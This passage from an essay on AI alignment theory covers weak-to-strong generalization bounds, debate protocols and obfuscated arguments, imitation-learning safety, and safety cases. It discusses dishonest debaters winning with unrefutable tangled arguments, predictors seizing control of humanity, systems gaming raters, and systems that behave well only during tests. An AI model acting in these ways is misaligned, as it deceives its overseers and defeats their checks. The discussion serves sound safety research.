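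Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a relation that involves a quantity anyone can measure without true labels. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's after training. For tasks in which the answer is a number, they proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

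where both errors are also average squared differences, this time from the truth. The more the student fails to reproduce its teacher, the more it has gained.

The proof is geometric. In the simplest case, the rules the student could learn form a straight line, and the teacher's rule is a point off the line. The student picks the point on the line nearest to the teacher. If the truth also lies on the line, then the truth, the student and the teacher form a right-angled triangle, so the student's squared error equals the teacher's squared error minus the misfit. If the triangle's sides are 3, 4 and 5, the teacher's squared error is 25, the misfit is 16, and the student's squared error is 9. If the set of rules is curved but convex, the student's squared error is at most this difference. The set is convex when developers adjust only the last layer of a network.

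If the student's class contains the teacher's rule, the student can copy it perfectly. The misfit is then zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain, so the naive expectation holds in this special case. Burns and colleagues saw roughly this result when they put the teacher's answers in the prompt.

The result depends most on realizability, the assumption that the student can represent the true function. Charikar and colleagues show that a small violation adds only a small error term. They then tested a large violation by swapping the models' roles, so that the teacher had the better internal representation of the data. The misfit was about equal to the student's loss in accuracy. In another test, they gave both models much less data for learning their representations. The larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one, and the misfit again measured a loss in accuracy.

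A developer who observes a large misfit therefore can't tell from that number whether the student has corrected its teacher or misunderstood the task. In experiments on predicting the properties of molecules, the misfit was still useful for comparing students. Charikar and colleagues subtracted it from the teacher's error for eight different teachers, and on one dataset the student with the lowest result also had the lowest true error. The results were too optimistic (0.90 for that student, whose true error was 1.07), and calculating them required knowing the teacher's true error.

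In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification. They also removed the convexity assumption by blending several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

### Later work on failures

Burns and colleagues noticed that students with much weaker teachers often improved early in training and then got worse, even before finishing one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that point requires correct labels.

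Theorists have since reproduced this pattern. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple image-processing network that learns from an even simpler one. With abundant data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo the improvement. With scarce data, the student overfits, and the amount of data determines whether the overfitting is harmless. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error, which also give a reason not to train for too long. The bounds show that the student depends on a teacher that generalizes well and is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

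*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) developed a theory of the original hope that weak labels draw out features the strong model has already learned. This is the right thing to study for alignment, because the method can only draw out what the model has learned. The model may have learned what people mean by "honest" well enough to correct its raters, or it may have learned even better what raters will accept as honest. In the second case, weak labels would favour the wrong concept, since that concept fits the labels better.

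### The 2018 theorem about debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two copies of an AI system to argue before a human judge. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge rewards the one who gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

In their theoretical analysis, a judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, those for which a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

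A debate about a long computation shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose one debater claims that a program with about a billion steps outputs "yes", and states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. The opponent chooses the half it considers wrong, and the first debater states the memory's contents halfway through that half. After 30 rounds, one step is left, and the judge can check it by hand. If the original claim was false, at least one half is wrong in every round, so an opponent who always picks a wrong half will win.

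The opponent has to know which half is wrong. The theorem guarantees this by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. It also assumes the judge can reliably answer the small question at the end.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments with human debaters and judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous term and settle on its meaning only after hearing the reply, a tactic that cross-examination could expose.

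The debate experiments left one problem unsolved. A dishonest debater can often construct a long argument that must contain a fatal error, although neither debater can find it. The honest debater can say that the argument is wrong but can't point to the wrong step. The judge can't reject every argument in which nobody can find an error, because that would also rule out correct arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor of x. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have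 to factor x to know which. It can only guess, and it has to guess again in every later round.

This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor x. Irving, Brown-Cohen and a colleague had earlier proposed a version of debate in which honest debaters need only limited computation. It avoids obfuscation by requiring them to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large piece of software, they would have to document every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

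### Prover-estimator debate

The newer protocol keeps the short debates, but the second debater now only has to say how likely each step is to be true, instead of choosing the false step.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. The prover breaks its argument into a few smaller claims, and the estimator assigns them probabilities.
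3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.
5. In each round, the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one. The stakes rise from round to round.

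The example of the ten ranges is simplest if exactly one range contains a factor, so that exactly one claim is false. The estimator can be certain that one claim is false and still give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't tell which claim is false any better than the estimator can, so it will probably pick a true one. The estimator is then off by only 10 percentage points, or by about 1 point if the prover repeats the obfuscation in the next round, so the prover gains very little from it.

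The same defence works against some honest provers. If an argument needs all ten of its steps to be true, an estimator can give each step a 90% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion. The prover can then only show that the estimate for a step was off by 10 points. To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument is ρ-stable, which means that if each step is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For an argument that needs ten steps to be true, ρ is 10. Their example of a stable argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, based on two thirds of the studies finding this. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

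If an honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim and has a stable argument, it can win against any estimator. Against a dishonest prover, an estimator can avoid losing on average, whether or not the argument is stable, using not much more computing power than the prover. The protocol may therefore reject a true conclusion that lacks a stable argument, but it shouldn't reward a false one, which is safer than the reverse. The need for a stable argument does limit what debate can be used for, since many mathematical proofs fail if a single step does.

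The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one step is true given the others), and the proof did not work. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and repaired the theorem with the definition above, which uses each step's probability on its own.

### From equilibrium to training

The guarantee for a trained system holds at, or close enough to, any equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator gives its best response. The prover then answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, or above 95% when ε = 0.01.

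The conditions are demanding even in a modest case, with five rounds of breaking claims down, three smaller claims each time and ρ = 2. The prover must know the answers, and its argument must be stable, on all but about one in 6,400 questions. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of about 60 billion, before one multiplies it by the length of the question and the square of the number of rounds. (It is an upper limit, so a much smaller estimator may do.)

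Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers can train debaters with standard methods that converge to this kind of equilibrium. Their theorems don't establish whether training large neural networks converges to it. They prove that a good estimator exists, but gradient descent might not find it. They also suggest that developers could use the prover's average reward to tell whether training has worked, since the reward stays low if the prover can't support its answers. That check fails if the estimator is poorly trained, because a prover can then earn a high reward for wrong answers.

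Experiments with language models as both debaters and judges have shown some positive signs on standard datasets. They don't settle the question about convergence, because a debate can help a judge on questions of ordinary difficulty even if the debaters are far from any equilibrium.

### The cost of deciding early

Experiments on weak-to-strong training showed that a simple change to the training target could recover most of the gap on many language tasks, and gave direct evidence that reward models are a harder case. A critic in 2023 could have dismissed the method because students copy their teachers, but this was an informal expectation, and work on noisy labels and co-training already contained exceptions to it. Without the experiments, nobody would have learned how well the method worked on language tasks or had such direct evidence of its weakness on reward models. A developer who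 trusted the method after seeing only the language results might have used it to train a reward model that recovered a tenth of the gap, and then optimized a more capable system against that model's errors.

Debate looked promising in theory, but the experiments were discouraging. A developer who relied on the 2018 theorem might have rewarded AI systems for winning debates, when one way to win was to make arguments too tangled to refute. The developer could not have detected this from the judges' verdicts. Rejecting debate after the human experiments would have been easier to defend, since the researchers who ran them had no solution. But the experiments had shown which assumption failed, so theorists knew what to change. If they had abandoned debate then, they would not have developed a later protocol that, unlike the original, does not need debaters with unlimited computing power, though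 it is too early to say how much that loss would have mattered for real AI systems.

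## How researchers decide between rejecting, tolerating and revising

When experiments exposed a flaw in debate, researchers could have dropped the method, used it anyway or changed the theory behind it. The field has no agreed rule for making that choice. In practice, people appeal to five considerations:

- whether the proposal depends on the assumption that fails
- whether the theoretical result survives a weaker assumption
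- whether the theory predicted anything in advance
- how good the theory is as a whole
- how much a mistake would cost

They can point in different directions for the same proposal.

### Finding the assumption that failed

No real system satisfies every assumption of a theorem, so a false assumption isn't enough reason to reject a proposal or a theory. UK AISI asks for reasonable assurance that a gap in the theory of training is inconsequential, and the same standard works for false assumptions. For example, the theory that lets engineers carry a learning rate from a small network to a large one describes networks of infinite width. No such network exists, but engineers can check that the method works. It would be much worse if a regret bound for a surgical robot assumed that the robot could undo any mistake.

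The standard is hard to apply when nobody knows which assumption has failed. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906. A theory yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, for instance about the measuring instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these premises must be false, but physicists can't deduce which. One of Duhem's examples was the theory that light consists of particles. Together with Newton's other assumptions, it implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found in 1850 that it travels more slowly in water. According to Duhem, this refuted the assumptions only as a group, and a physicist could have kept the idea that light consists of particles and changed the account of how water acts on them. He thought physicists had to rely on good sense to decide which assumptions to change.

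Suppose a bound limits a reward model's error rate to 1%, but the model gets 10% of requests wrong after deployment. The requests may have changed since training, the developers may have used the test data to choose the model, or the proof may be wrong. The developers can narrow down the cause by testing the model on fresh requests from the original source. If the error rate is 1%, the requests have changed and the theory doesn't need revising. If it is 10%, collecting newer requests won't fix the problem.

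Kosoy similarly has to decide what is at fault, because AIXI lacks the guarantees she wants for several reasons. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she attributes the problems with traps and password games to the way theorists usually define guarantees, but she thinks the definition of the agent might be at fault for nonrealizability. Someone who designs both the agent and the standard can excuse any failure by lowering the standard, so a revised guarantee has to rule out some bad behaviour. Kosoy's bound for delegation does this, since an agent that fell into a trap early on would lose far more reward than the bound allows.

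### Trying a weaker assumption

Once researchers know which assumption is false, they can check whether a weaker one gives the same result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald did this for the averaged no-free-lunch theorem, noting that it also holds for some unequal weightings of worlds.

Other results collapse. For some simple families of environments, an agent can achieve nearly the best possible average performance with a practical amount of computation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that these results assume there are no traps. Without that assumption, the problem is NP-hard, so most theorists believe that no fast general method for it exists. This is true even if the agent considers only a few hypotheses and none of them involves chance. So a proposal that cites such an algorithm but has to work in a world with traps can't claim a slightly weaker version of the guarantee. (The hardness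 is itself a worst-case result, and a particular problem with traps may be easy.)

Researchers can also check how much a result depends on arbitrary choices in a definition. The length of the shortest program that outputs some object depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters when the shortest program is a billion bits long. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same ideas to define an agent's intelligence as, roughly, its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. Kosoy objects that no comparable theorem limits how much this measure depends on the language. A safety rule that restricted every system above a certain score could therefore restrict different systems depending on the language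 chosen.

Theorists can always find another way to weaken an assumption, and a result that holds under one may fail under another. In the work on weak-to-strong generalization, a small violation of realizability added only a small error, but a large one turned the predicted gain into a loss. A theorist who has tested a result against mild violations may not know how it behaves under the severe ones that a new kind of AI system could produce.

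### Predictions made in advance

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) reply to a book in which Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors complain that the book's chapter on why training produces misaligned AI has about 800 words of fictional dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but practically no empirical research. They want a theory of deep learning that is supported by evidence and makes testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence.

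Thermodynamics supports the demand for predictions, even though it might seem to show that a good theory can concern only extreme cases. It sets a limit on the efficiency of any engine, and engineers can build thousands of ordinary engines without coming near that limit. But people trust the limit because the same theory makes many successful predictions about ordinary engines.

A more serious problem is that people may disagree about what a theory predicted. In 2008, Yudkowsky mocked the hope that neural networks would become intelligent because they resemble the brain. Critics now cite the success of neural networks as evidence against his arguments about alignment. His defenders answer that he rejected only the inference from resemblance. The dispute has lasted partly because his remarks weren't forecasts that anyone could score.

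The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a series of repairs to a theory progressive if it predicts new facts and some of the predictions succeed, and degenerating if it only accommodates known facts. For example, when Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. They tried the same repair for Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found the planet they proposed.

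The theory of deep learning has also had both. Nagarajan and Kolter found that some of the bounds meant to rescue uniform convergence got worse with more data while the networks got better, so that repair didn't even fit the known facts. The theory of learning rates did much better, because engineers could use its prediction about larger networks. Infra-Bayesianism is harder to classify because it has led to new theorems but, so far, to no confirmed predictions about real AI systems.

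Lakatos conceded that a degenerating programme can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that researchers therefore can't use Lakatos's standard to decide when to give up unless it includes a time limit, and that any particular limit might be too short. For example, someone who applied the standard in the 1990s might well have abandoned deep learning. Kosoy told Petillo that deep learning's algorithms had existed in some form for decades before the field took off around 2010, when people had got the details right and had suitable hardware.

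### Judging a theory as a whole

Kosoy thinks it's a mistake to judge a theory by attacking its assumptions one at a time. She makes this point about expected utility theory, which says that a rational agent chooses whatever has the best outcome on average, by some measure of how good outcomes are. Theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and by Leonard Savage, show that any agent whose choices satisfy a few natural conditions behaves this way. Critics often dispute one of the conditions, and Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the theorems are pieces of evidence and that nobody should expect a watertight proof.

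She puts more weight on what people have built on the idea, including control theory, game theory and the theory of reinforcement learning. She starts with plausible assumptions, tries to build a theory, and sees whether it is rich, fits well with other knowledge, explains things and is useful in practice. She treats each of these as evidence that the theory is on the right track. If the attempt fails, people have probably still learned something.

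Kosoy is interested in guarantees that hold in each environment separately, partly because of what they could explain. Evolution selected people for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents satisfy some general guarantee of this kind. A theory that derived the guarantee from plausible assumptions would explain this range of abilities, which AIXI's average performance over many imaginary worlds does not.

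Game theory and reinforcement learning theory mostly assume expected utility from the start, so their agreement is weak evidence that the assumption is true. Practical success is better evidence, because a controller designed to keep an aircraft stable could have failed. But that success may not carry over to an agent that has to make irreversible choices in an unfamiliar world.

Kosoy's programme has had little practical use so far. In 2023 she judged its progress good given the hours people had spent on it, and said that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole endeavour. This is a reasonable case for continuing the research, but it is less help to a developer who has to choose a training method this year, since a theory can take decades to become useful.

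### What a mistake would cost

UK AISI takes the cost of errors into account when it asks for more than an average-case bound in settings where one mistake could be a disaster. A simple calculation makes the idea more precise. Let p be the probability that an objection to a proposal is right. If it is right and people accept the proposal anyway, they lose C. If it is wrong and they reject the proposal, they lose D, the value of a good proposal. Accepting costs pC on average and rejecting costs (1 − p)D, so they should reject if

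p > D / (C + D)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying a faulty system would cause a loss of 100 and giving up a good one would cause a loss of 5. The threshold for rejecting deployment is then about a 5% chance that the objection is right. In a small, well-contained experiment on the same system, a fault might cause a loss of only 1. If giving up the experiment also causes a loss of 5, the threshold is about 83%. An objection with a 30% chance of being right is therefore enough to rule out deployment but not the experiment.

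The developer could also test the system and deploy it only if it passes. Suppose testing adds a loss of 1, always passes a good system, and misses a real fault with probability m. With p at 30%, the expected loss is 30 for deploying without a test, 3.5 for rejecting, and 1 + 30m for testing first. Testing is better than rejecting only if m is below about 8%, which means catching about 92% of real faults or more. This may be feasible for a clumsy system, but m could be close to 1 for a system that recognizes tests and behaves well during them.

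The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of C and D. If C represents human extinction and someone sets it at a million while D stays at 5, the threshold falls to about 0.0005%, and almost any objection, even a very poor one, justifies rejection. People may also underestimate D. Kosoy argues that humanity will need powerful AI systems for protection against dangerous ones, so rejecting a good protective system could also be a disaster. If C and D are both 100, the threshold rises to 50%.

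### Cohen and Hutter on imitation

These considerations all bear on a dispute about whether it's safe to train AI systems to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. Both also worked on the imitation learner that asks for help.

Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate people extremely poorly, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate them well. They conclude that anyone who claims otherwise needs a rigorous argument, and they reject six existing ones. They don't claim that imitators are harmless in every way. A faithful imitator of people might commit fraud, for example.

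One of the six comes from Yudkowsky. An excellent predictor of human behaviour has to decide where to direct its attention. The part of the system that decides this has the goal of predicting accurately, and it could best achieve that goal by first taking control of humanity and using all available resources.

Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would need a model of what its decisions affect. In the simpler model, they affect only the computation that produces the next prediction. In a more complicated one, they also affect the computer as a physical object and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that the intermediate steps of a calculation have no visible effects outside the computer. A learner that prefers simple explanations will settle on the simpler model, so it will have no reason to look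 for ways to influence the world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the more complicated model is longer even if a good predictor of people already needs a detailed model of Earth, including the computer. To choose between actions, an agent has to compare what would happen under each of them, including those it doesn't take. A description of Earth includes only the action that the computer actually takes, so the more complicated model has to add a rule for inserting the alternatives.

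Another argument, from Paul Christiano, describes a scenario he considers possible rather than likely. A predictor's hypotheses might include one in which intelligent beings in another universe produce its data on purpose. These beings would hope that someone is simulating them to make predictions. After a long series of accurate outputs, they would insert a well-timed mistake to gain influence over our world.

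To do this, the beings would have to choose which world to imitate, presumably by picking at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. Cohen and Hutter point out that the predictor could use the same random choice directly and leave out the beings. If describing the beings and their plan took 50 extra bits (an invented figure), a predictor that halves a hypothesis's weight for each bit would give the version with the beings about one quadrillionth of the weight of the direct version. In another use of the "proves too much" test, they add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe that someone is deliberately feeding us our own experiences.

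These replies are persuasive for a system that only predicts what people would do, but weaker for one that developers then train by reinforcement learning on long tasks. During a task, such a system sends messages, runs programs and sees the results, so its experience no longer fits the model in which its decisions have no outside effects.

### Kosoy on useful imitation

Kosoy's worry about imitation is compatible with much of this, since it concerns imitators that would have to act far outside their data to protect humanity. Kosoy broadly agreed when Petillo suggested that developers would eventually add something like reinforcement learning to make such systems more creative.

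The two sides therefore disagree about whether an imitator stays accurate in the situations where people use it. If its job is to answer letters or fix ordinary software, its training data contain many similar cases, so the assumption that it stays accurate is close to true. If its job is to defend the world against superhuman AI, developers have no human behaviour to compare its decisions with, because no person has ever done anything comparable.

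The argument for safety also needs to hold for an imitator that is only approximately accurate. Suppose that at each step the system has a probability of at most η of departing from what the person would have done. Over n steps, the chance of any departure is at most nη. Keeping this bound to 1% over a million steps requires an η of at most one in 100 million. Even if testers could recognize every departure, they would need to observe about 300 million steps without one to establish this with 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the test. Most departures would be harmless, so this calculation greatly overstates the danger of a clumsy imitator. Cohen and Hutter are right that a takeover would be easy to distinguish from human behaviour, but only in the sense that people would notice it when it happened, which might be too late.

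The safety result for the learner that asks for help doesn't assume that training and use are similar. It relies instead on the assumption that the learner has a correct model of the demonstrator, which is also false in practice.

No experiment has yet clearly distinguished between the two positions. Emergent misalignment supports Kosoy's point that people can't predict how an imitator will generalize, since the models in those experiments learned by imitating examples. It doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter, because their claim is about extinction and because people have often written fiction in which AI enslaves humanity, which the models could be imitating. A more informative experiment would give imitators tasks increasingly unlike their training data, to see whether they stop behaving like people while still competent.

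The theories on each side don't settle the matter either. The replies to Yudkowsky and Christiano rely on a preference for simple models, which explains a lot about learning in general. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe a model, as Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasize, and nobody has measured which of the rival models would be simpler for a real network. Kosoy's theory can't yet describe what deep networks learn. She told Petillo she hoped others would eventually work this out so that she could integrate it into her theory.

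For now, the consequences of being wrong favour judging each use of imitation separately. Researchers can study imitators, and people can use them for familiar work, without relying on the kind of generalization that worries Kosoy. Her objection is much more likely to be right about a system that has to outthink every human, and such a system's failure could be irreversible. That is a good reason not to rely on imitation alone for protection, unless the only alternative is no protection.

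### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. Requiring them would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Kosoy's standard does. A project without a convincing argument would have to wait, even if nobody had found a specific fault in it.

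Before a training run, a developer has no finished model to test and has to extrapolate from smaller ones, so predictions are especially valuable. The developer could write down how often it expects the new model to deceive users or try to get around restrictions, and reviewers could compare these forecasts with the results. After several runs, reviewers would know how far to trust the developer's next safety case. A good record would still be weak evidence about a model with abilities that none of its predecessors had.

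A developer can make a safety case for a training run without a theorem about learning. If they isolate the model from the internet and other important systems, they can argue that the run will be safe whatever the model learns. This reduces C in the cost calculation, so an objection about generalization might no longer be strong enough to stop the run. The same argument wouldn't justify deployment, because a useful model has to affect the outside world. It also depends on assumptions about the isolation, and a developer who wants to start training has an incentive not to check them too closely.

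### Machine-written mathematics

Theory may become easier to produce. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had little time to examine any of the manuscripts.

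If AI systems can produce reliable proofs, a missing guarantee will become stronger evidence against a proposal. In the earlier example, where 20% of proposals would work, the lack of a guarantee hardly lowered a proposal's chances. If AI-generated proofs gave half of the good proposals a guarantee and none of the bad ones, the chance that a proposal without one would work would fall from 20% to about 11%. That drop is still not enough to justify rejecting every such proposal.

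If proofs took little effort to produce, it would also be easier to test a result under many weaker assumptions, which is slow work for human theorists. This would help less with choosing the assumptions, because a computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises without checking whether they are true of a real AI system. For example, a proof checker would probably have caught the error in the first version of the theorem about prover-estimator debate, but it couldn't have shown whether the arguments that real debaters make are stable.
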